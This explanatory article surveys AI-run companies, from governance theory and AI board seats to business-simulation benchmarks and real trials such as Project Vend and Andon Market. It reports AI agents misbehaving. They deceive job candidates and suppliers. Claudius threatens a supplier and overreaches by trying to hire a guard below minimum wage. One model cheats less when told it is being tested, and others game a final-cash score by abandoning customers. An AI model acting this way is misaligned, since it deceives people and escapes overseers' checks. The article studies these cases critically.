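# Fully autonomous corporations and the delegation of management decisions to AI

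## What it means for AI to run a company

A fully autonomous corporation is a company in which no person makes or approves any management decision. AI systems set prices, hire staff, borrow money and choose which markets to enter. It is the extreme case of a broader category, the AI-run company, in which AI systems make most management decisions but people may still own the firm, sit on its board or do its physical work. Legal scholars have discussed the extreme case for decades under various names. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025), a dissertation on automated boards, traces the idea from Meir Dan-Cohen's "personless corporation" to the "self-driving" company of John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller.

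### How people govern a company

A corporation is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and can sue in its own name, separately from its investors. In *Robots in the Boardroom*, Möslein lists four further features that corporations share across countries, taken from the standard comparative work on company law. Shareholders can lose what they invested but no more. They can sell their shares. They vote and collect profits roughly in proportion to the capital they put in. They leave management to a board of directors they periodically elect, which decides everything except the most fundamental matters.

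The board appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a finance chief, to run the company from day to day, and the officers hire managers. At each step, someone delegates by giving another party the authority to make decisions within limits they set, and they can usually withdraw that authority.

Shareholders of a listed company have to delegate its management. There may be many thousands of them, they change every day, and they mostly know little about the business, so they could not agree on a supplier, let alone a strategy. Delegation creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see all they know or do. For example, a chief executive may prefer a bigger company to a more profitable one, and shareholders may not be able to tell which goal an acquisition serves. Board elections,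 pay tied to results and directors' fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company are partial remedies. Möslein points out that lawmakers designed these remedies with human decision-makers in mind.

The owners' reasons for delegating do not require the delegate to be a person. In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation well before 1985. But he expected people to keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning the work where they were least inferior to machines relative to cost. He thought this would leave fewer clerks and factory hands and more people in personal services. Computers would take over much of middle management's routine decision-making. In Romanova's summary, top managers would keep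 the tasks that call for emotional contact with workers.

Simon's predicted date was wrong by decades, but his distinction between what machines can do and what it pays to have them do has held up better. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had already argued that as the programming problems were solved, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

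### AI agents, and who really decides

A firm might now delegate management to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a bank card. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes one that the Israeli startup Swan AI sells to other firms. The client specifies the kind of customer it wants, the campaign's aims and some basic message templates. An ordinary chatbot would only draft an email, but the agent compiles a list of prospects, writes to them, follows up, changes its approach according to the replies, and books a meeting with a human salesperson, who closes the deal.

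"AI manager" here means an AI agent with authority over a business or over other workers, human or AI. Swan's sales agent is not one, because it does a job without managing anything.

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate are choosing one project from several that look alike at first. Some of the projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the boss succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e.

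The boss holds formal authority throughout. If she learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate learns this, the subordinate proposes a project, and she accepts it provided their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. Under that condition, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, where E and e are the probabilities that the boss and the subordinate, respectively, learn what the projects are worth. Suppose a manager investigates properly one time in ten, and an AI system has a well-founded proposal nine times in ten. The manager still approves every decision, but the system's choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of them.

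Whether a boss should mind a subordinate having real authority depends on how likely they are to favour the same project. Aghion and Tirole call this probability α, and write B for what the boss's favourite project is worth to her. Her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, where E and e are the probabilities that she and the subordinate, respectively, learn what the projects are worth. She loses little by signing unread when α is near 1, but when α is low she has given real authority to a party that wants something else.

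The boss in the model also has a reason to hold back. The more often she overrules a subordinate, the less the subordinate gains from investigating, so he investigates less. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and this part may not apply to AI. An AI system that works just as hard however often people overrule it would remove one of the drawbacks of supervision. The boss's time would still be scarce, and an agent that produces proposals faster than anyone can read them lowers E.

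### Two scales of delegation

Calling a company "autonomous" conflates how much authority its AI systems have with what that authority covers, and it helps to keep the two separate.

The first scale has four steps. At the lowest, the AI system advises and a person decides. At the second, it prepares a decision and carries it out only after a named person approves. At the third, it acts unless someone vetoes the decision, and at the highest, it acts alone. The second and third steps differ in what happens when the responsible person is busy or asleep. A decision that requires approval does not take effect, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead.

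The second scale is the kind of decision, which roughly follows the corporate hierarchy. Managers handle daily operations, officers handle staff and money, and boards decide strategy. Owners make the final decisions about the company's purpose and existence, including its charter, sale and closure. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Daily operations | Staff and money | Strategy | Purpose and existence |
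|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI advises** | Suggests a price | Ranks job applicants | Compares markets to enter | Models the effects of a merger |
| **AI acts after approval** | Places an order once a manager signs | Dismisses a worker once an officer agrees | Launches a product once the board votes for it | Sells the company once the owners agree |
| **AI acts unless vetoed** | Changes prices overnight unless stopped | Moves budgets after a day's notice | Leaves a market unless the board objects | Starts to wind up the company unless the owners object |
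| **AI acts alone** | Reorders stock | Hires, pays and dismisses | Chooses products and markets | Rewrites the charter or closes the firm |

A company will usually fall into several cells at once. Here, it counts as AI-run when its AI systems occupy the lower two rows in most of the first three columns, and as fully autonomous when they occupy the bottom row in all three. Counting decisions would give the wrong answer, because a retailer's software may change ten thousand prices in the same week that the board makes one acquisition, and the acquisition may matter more.

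Even enthusiasts tend to leave the fourth column to people. Bohnsack and de Wet, who write about the "autonomous business model", say that owners and leaders would still set the high-level goals and constraints. They compare such a firm to a self-driving car in which a person sets the destination and can intervene in an emergency. A company could therefore be fully autonomous in its management and still have an owner who can shut it down.

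Romanova reports another scale, from the consulting firm Accenture, in which AI moves from assistant (taking notes, tracking decisions) to advisor (developing scenarios, generating options) to actor (making decisions, budgeting, changing the status quo). The actor stage covers three of the four steps above, and most disputes about human control concern the differences between those three steps.

### What is not an AI-run company

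A company whose factory has no workers can still be run entirely by people, if they decide what to make, what to charge and whether to build a second plant. Conversely, an AI-run company might employ hundreds of people and automate no physical work.

Software that schedules workers comes closer, since assigning shifts is a management decision. Bohnsack and de Wet cite Uber, where algorithms dispatch drivers and set fares in real time. They classify such firms as AI-augmented because people still write the objectives and policies and step in when something unusual happens. In the grid, the software acts alone in the first column and has little influence in the others.

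A very small firm can use many AI tools without being run by AI. Swan AI has three founders and more than twenty internal agents, and in March 2025 its chief executive announced the aim of reaching $30 million in yearly recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. Reaching that target would not make the firm AI-run as long as the founders choose the product, the market and the budget. Headcount is a poor guide because the definition depends on who makes the decisions.

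In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), programs on a blockchain apply the rules and manage the funds. Despite the word "autonomous", these programs may contain no AI and merely carry out rules that people wrote or votes that token-holders cast.

### The AI executives announced since 2014

Companies have been announcing AI directors and chief executives for more than a decade. These companies score poorly on the grid, although they are the obvious candidates to be called AI-run.

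Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invests in the life sciences, called a program named VITAL "an equal member of its Board of Directors" in a press release that *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014) quotes with some derision. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on investments like the other members. Möslein found, however, that VITAL never became a director under Hong Kong law, did not at first have an equal vote on all financial decisions, and had the status of an observer. Someone at the firm conceded that it was not really AI yet.

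So far this is a publicity story, but Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, said in a 2017 Nikkei interview, reposted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, that the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without VITAL's corroboration. That let a program with no formal authority block any investment. It could not make one, and the human members could presumably have dropped the rule at any time, but while they kept it VITAL had real authority over the firm's main business. Kaminskiy claimed that the program, which drew on more than 50 risk parameters, saved the fund from collapse by keeping it out of "overhyped projects". His word is the only evidence for this. The arrangement also reverses the first scale, since people proposed investments and the software approved them.

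In 2022, two more companies gave AI an executive title. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, named a virtual executive called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary, and the spirits company Dictador made a humanoid robot called Mika its experimental chief executive. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, which draws on reporting by Forbes, both served as decision-support tools, and human executives at both companies still made the major decisions. That puts Tang Yu and Mika in the top row of the grid, where people are free to ignore the AI's output. More recent ventures are less prestigious but belong much further down the grid. An AI agent runs Andon Market, a single shop, and the startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a small online business and give its AI control of pricing, marketing and finance.

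International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, claimed less for its system. In 2024 it created the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, a product of the technology company G42. According to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), Aiden follows the board's discussion live, picks out themes, and offers data and recommendations. It has no vote that anyone could overrule, so "observer" is the most accurate of these titles.

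The strongest candidate is SKAI, which joined the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, in September 2025. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls it a digital independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model inside a closed system and analyses regulations, the fund's internal documents and every board decision since 2008. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, mentions votes on strategic and financial questions, and Ospanov lists among the board's powers pricing shares, approving large borrowings and buying stakes in other companies. On paper, SKAI reaches the second and third columns with a share of formal authority that none of its predecessors had.

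Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists eight members, including the prime minister as chair, so the seven human members can outvote SKAI on anything. The government, as sole shareholder, appoints the members and can remove them early. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the national railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Ospanov notes that human operators also have to upload the papers for SKAI, configure its participation in meetings and sign any absentee ballot for it.

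Even the vote may not be valid, because Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. The financial regulator confirmed in a reply to a shareholders' association that this rule covers every joint-stock company, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*.

*SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (BAQ.KZ, 2026) reports how SKAI has used its vote, as described by the fund's managing director for digitalisation at a government briefing in January 2026. SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven agenda items. It gave an opinion on every item and voted in favour of practically all of them, as did the other members. SKAI has one of eight votes, so it could change a result only if the other seven were almost evenly divided, and nothing in the account suggests that they ever were. SKAI's opinions may have swayed the human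 members before they voted, which would be real authority of a kind, but near-unanimous votes cannot show whether they did.

VITAL had no vote but could stop an investment, whereas SKAI has a vote but has not visibly changed a decision. A board seat is therefore weak evidence about who runs a company, and Samruk-Kazyna's less ceremonial systems may deserve more attention than SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports more than 35 AI agents working in hiring, finance, procurement, legal support and investment. The fund plans to extend them to the companies it owns, and it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. Officially, all of this belongs in the top row of the grid, where the AI advises and a person decides. How much of it stays there depends on how often the person who signs has looked into the matter independently, and the fund has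 published no figure for that.

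## AI managers tested in simulated businesses

Giving an AI agent a simulated company and some starting money, then measuring how much it has at the end, tests its ability to manage a company more directly than giving it a seat on a board. A simulated year takes hours, and nobody loses a job or their savings if the agent fails. Researchers can also restart the same company from the same first day with a different model in charge, which they cannot do with a real firm, where good management is hard to tell from luck. However, testers have to invent the customers, suppliers and setbacks, so the agent faces only the difficulties they thought of.

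### A simulated car company

From February to July 2024, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o model play the chief executive of a car company. The people were students from Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to the researchers' own account, *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). The game simulated the American car market using real data on sales, past prices and how demand responded to price, along with economic trends and the effects of Covid-19. Players made strategic decisions for each financial year, according to heise online's *AI as boss*, and a simulated board could dismiss them.

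GPT-4o beat the human players on profitability and market share, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, but the board dismissed it sooner. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, told Business Insider that the model handled changes poorly when they were abrupt or required a new way of thinking. The human players were students and bankers, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4o would compare with an experienced car executive. In later tests, AI managers have also achieved good results but failed in ways that ended their tenure.

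### One vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in which an agent runs a single simulated vending machine (Backlund and Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day.

The agent searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers, then orders by email. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real firms. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. The agent cannot handle them, so it instructs a second agent, standing in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history and has to keep notes on anything older.

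A formula determines what customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of −1.5, for example, charging 10% above the reference price cuts sales by about 15%. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random noise.

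In this first version, a run lasted 2,000 messages or until the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844, ahead of the other seven models. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

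Most collapses began when an agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent gave the instruction to restock the machine, which failed because the goods were due later that day. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In one run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

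Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents' limited memory explained why their sales stopped. The day on which a model's memory filled up correlated only weakly with the day on which its sales stopped (0.17). Nine models are too few to rule out memory as a cause, but GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

### The scores in late 2026

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run now lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. They are scored only on their final bank balance, so unsold stock counts for nothing.

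The table gives results for selected models. They come from the company's leaderboard, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Balance after one year, from $500 (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
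| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2025 because the rules and run length have changed. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported second-version scores of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. The best score has roughly doubled since. According to Andon Labs, the leading models are good at finding or negotiating low prices and keep working at a steady rate through the whole year. The models of early 2025 could not work that steadily.

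Newer models do not always score higher. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The scores also do not include the cost of running the manager. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in OpenAI fees, which is more than the business's starting capital. GPT-6 Sol earns 93% as much and costs $104.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model's $16,500 is about a quarter of that. The estimate is a calculation rather than the result of a person playing, and the only human score described for either version of the benchmark is the $844 from one newcomer in 2025.

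### From a machine to a whole firm

Running a vending machine involves daily operations and a little money management, but it doesn't require choosing a market or setting staff policy. Several benchmarks from 2026 simulate larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending test to several sites and lists others that cover a supermarket, a single online store, and up to four online stores sharing a warehouse.

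Skyfall AI, the startup that plans to buy an online business for its AI to run, had already built Mini Amusement Parks, a business game in which people can compete against AI agents' scores. In its launch post, *Can current AI systems actually run a business?*, the company said that current models failed at the basics an AI chief executive would need, and asked how anyone could trust a language model with a real business if it could not run a toy one. Skyfall has a commercial interest in that verdict because it is developing an AI chief executive itself, and the game came out before any of the models in the table above. The question is still fair, but failing at a toy business is a much stronger reason to keep an agent away from a real one than succeeding is to hand one over.

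*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. The models had to manage employees, choose contracts and meet a growing payroll, and some clients tried to exploit them. Only three models consistently finished with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, and GLM-5 came close with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost. Taking on too much work at once was a common cause of failure.

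*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. An AI agent runs a subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large clients and decides how much computing capacity to pay for. It can query the company's databases and write programs to analyse the data. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, complaints and social media. During the run, competitors improve, customers' tastes change and the economy goes through cycles. The simulation ends early if cash falls below zero.

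Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. Only three of them ever finished with more than the original $1 million:

- Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run and went bankrupt in one of the three.
- GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice, both times around day 190.
- Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million and went bankrupt once.

Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but its best run ended with only $365,000. All the runs used the same random seed, which fixes the sequence of chance events, so the gap between $11.3 million and bankruptcy came largely from the agent's own choices. An investor with stakes in a hundred such companies might accept those odds, but someone who works for one of them or lends to it probably would not.

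A simple program that used no AI ended with $15.8 million, more than any of the 16 AI models. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. The comparison favored the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it in the same simulator and reported the best, whereas each agent faced the 500 days for the first time. Still, the result shows that the agents missed a simple and very profitable strategy. The researchers' loose estimate of the most that any strategy could earn is $2.2 billion.

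The software used to run a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them through their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, instead of a minimal set-up built for the test. The agents took far fewer actions per simulated day with those tools. A low score may therefore reflect the tools as much as the model's judgement.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) focuses on how to move resources between parts of a company, a decision made by top management. Its scenarios are invented, and it has no scores from human executives to compare with the models' scores. Research in this area often lacks such a comparison. The Cambridge experiment did include hundreds of human players, but the model they faced is now more than two years old.

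### How far a score carries over to a real company

An agent may notice that the business is simulated. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 did so in Vending-Bench 2 and recalled the paper describing how the simulated customers work. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for its goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this unwillingness to take risks. The suspicions were partly correct, since suppliers cheat and go bankrupt in the published description of the test.

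Other evidence suggests that such recognition changes how this model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, such a model may earn more and behave less honestly in a real shop than in a simulation.

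The simulated people are a weakness too. Chen and colleagues object that a supplier played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. They therefore used explicit rules for almost everything in their own simulator. But customers that follow rules can only behave in ways the designers included.

An agent scored on final cash can do well without keeping the business going. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both lost every customer well before day 500 and still finished with more cash than they started with. That is sensible if only final cash counts, but disastrous for an owner who wants the company to still be trading the following year. The final balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money, and some of the high scorers in Vending-Bench 2 lied to their suppliers.

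AI managers have done much worse outside simulation. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents running real vending machines, which used the models of 2025, had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In December 2026 the company began publishing results from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit with real money. One of the first businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures may improve. But these agents have to attract customers to an unknown shop, while in Vending-Bench a formula supplies them.

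## Shops, cafés and online firms handed to AI

Since early 2025, AI agents have run an office shop, a boutique, a café and three small online businesses, all with real customers and real money. Andon Labs set up the first three as experiments, the office shop jointly with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Skyfall AI bought the online businesses to test a product it is developing. Nobody ran a matching business under a human manager, so a loss in one of these trials may have come from the AI model, its tools, a business that no manager could have made profitable, or customers who treated the trial as a game.

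### A shop in an office

Project Vend began in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, all Anthropic employees, on the messaging platform Slack. Like the agents in Vending-Bench, it could search the web and had to keep notes to make up for its limited memory. It also had an email tool, but its emails reached no one outside the experiment. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves on request and, unknown to Claudius, posed as the wholesalers.

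Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it was bad at making money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

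The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

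Better tools might have prevented the losses on the cubes, since Claudius had no system for keeping track of the purchase price, but it is less clear that they would have prevented the discounts, because Claudius had already accepted the argument against them. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried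 to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it, as a prank, to believe it was human.

Anthropic does not know what set this off. It notes that the set-up was misleading in some ways, for instance in telling Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack. It also points out that many businesses run by similar models could go wrong at the same time for similar reasons.

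### An AI chief executive for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It received a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could send payment links, which let it collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

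Other AI agents also joined Claudius. One, called Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Another, Seymour Cash, became chief executive. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and all financial decisions needed its approval.

The shop did much better. It expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour Cash was not especially firm. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic says the business may have started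 to make money in spite of Seymour Cash.

Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, and tended to have the same blind spots. On some nights the two exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Copies of one model may fail to check each other's work, even when the organisation chart gives them separate roles. Clothius was more useful, and Anthropic thought this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

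Procedures helped more than pressure from above. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time of each newly requested product before replying. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy in a human firm, where a checklist preserves what earlier employees learned from their mistakes. The comparison seems apt because Claudius forgot so much. However, the model, tools, instructions and staffing all changed during the second phase, and Anthropic adds that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed.

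More ingenious customers still caused trouble. One engineer proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash suggested $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and the market price. If onions rose to $0.80, for example, the shop would owe $60. Since no onions would pass through the shop, the deal was a bet on their price. A 1958 US law bans this kind of contract for onions, but both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned it.

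When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to recruit the person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

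Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the set-up in their newsroom. The reporters found several ways to get goods for free, and *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) notes how quickly they manipulated the agent. The test matters because Anthropic did not control the newsroom, and the reporters had not had months to grow bored with testing the agent. Few ordinary shops face customers who work so hard to cheat them, though an AI-run shop known for generosity might attract some.

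By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that he did not think people could run the original vending business much better than the agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark, which he made at a Fortune conference. Petersson sells such tests, and his remark concerns a shop with captive customers and no shop assistants. Anthropic's account of the second phase also doesn't give the cost of the work done by the people who stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations.

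### A boutique in San Francisco

For its next trial, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month. It put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and access to the web. Luna's task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Andon Market opened in April 2026. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, and chose the stock of books, candles, prints and games. It also sets the prices and opening hours, and monitors the shop through its security cameras (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Human staff greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

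Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, gives more detail on who decides what. In one week Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals with artists and changed the staff schedule, without human sign-off. It referred broken software, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" to a group it calls the Board. The post is weak evidence because it is an AI system's description of its own independence, particularly as it was written to answer sceptics, but it fits the outside reports on daily operations and includes an admission that people are consulted on the larger questions.

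Luna found contractors on Yelp and advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. It interviewed candidates by phone and did not always tell them that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to Observer. Luna hired two full-time workers at first. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay whether or not the shop succeeds.

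The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, NDTV reports. The German retail news site etailment reports that the shop had income of about $20,000 over the period, and that Andon Labs has to pay a bill of about the same size for using Anthropic's models. If the money for that bill did not come out of Luna's account, the loss is closer to $59,000 than to $39,000.

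Petersson blames the losses on Luna's lenient management and weak business intuition, Ynet reports. There is some support for this. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, for example, when it normally sells for $25. However, Petersson's co-founder, Axel Backlund, had earlier told Observer that pricing was one of the things Luna did well. The rent matters more. Income of $20,000 over five months is $4,000 a month, so sales would have to almost double to cover the rent even if the goods cost nothing. Andon Labs chose the premises. A skilled human manager might have sold much more, or might have advised against opening a boutique on that street at that rent, but Luna's instructions did not include the option of doing something else with the money.

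Running the AI also cost about $4,000 a month, as much as the shop's entire revenue. A larger store could spread that cost over more sales, and AI prices are falling.

### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI boss fired a human employee, according to a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The sequence of events suggests that Luna played a smaller part in the decision than headlines implied.

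Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan reports that Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a further prompt to think harder about the worker's suitability, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) adds that Luna had advised that someone dismiss the worker in conversation, which in practice meant a human had to do it.

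People therefore raised the issue, asked Luna twice for a recommendation, approved its answer and delivered the news. An employee who is asked to reconsider a recommendation usually infers that the first one was unwelcome, and language models tend to pick up on such hints. Luna may have had some influence, since Andon Labs might have kept the worker if Luna had insisted on a warning. But the case is poor evidence that an AI manager will dismiss people on its own initiative. Luna had written "technically yes" in an earlier post about whether it could fire staff, but Andon Labs' conduct suggests that in practice it could only recommend dismissal.

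Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. According to etailment, Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Luna was also generous with days off, but its leniency did not make it a safe employer. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law, which protects workers, unless the staff themselves kept watch.

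The staff disagree about what it is like to work for Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a boss who was "a damn near non-entity". He said he worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Ynet quotes workers who found reporting to an algorithm "nauseating". Andon Labs guarantees the staff's pay, which probably makes it easier to be relaxed about an absent-minded manager than if their wages depended on the shop's takings.

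Accounts also differ on which model was responsible. According to Stan and an earlier Observer report, Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs wrote on social media that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs has said that it will try new models as they come out, so both accounts may be right. If so, the months of inaction and the final recommendation may have come from different models.

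### A café in Stockholm

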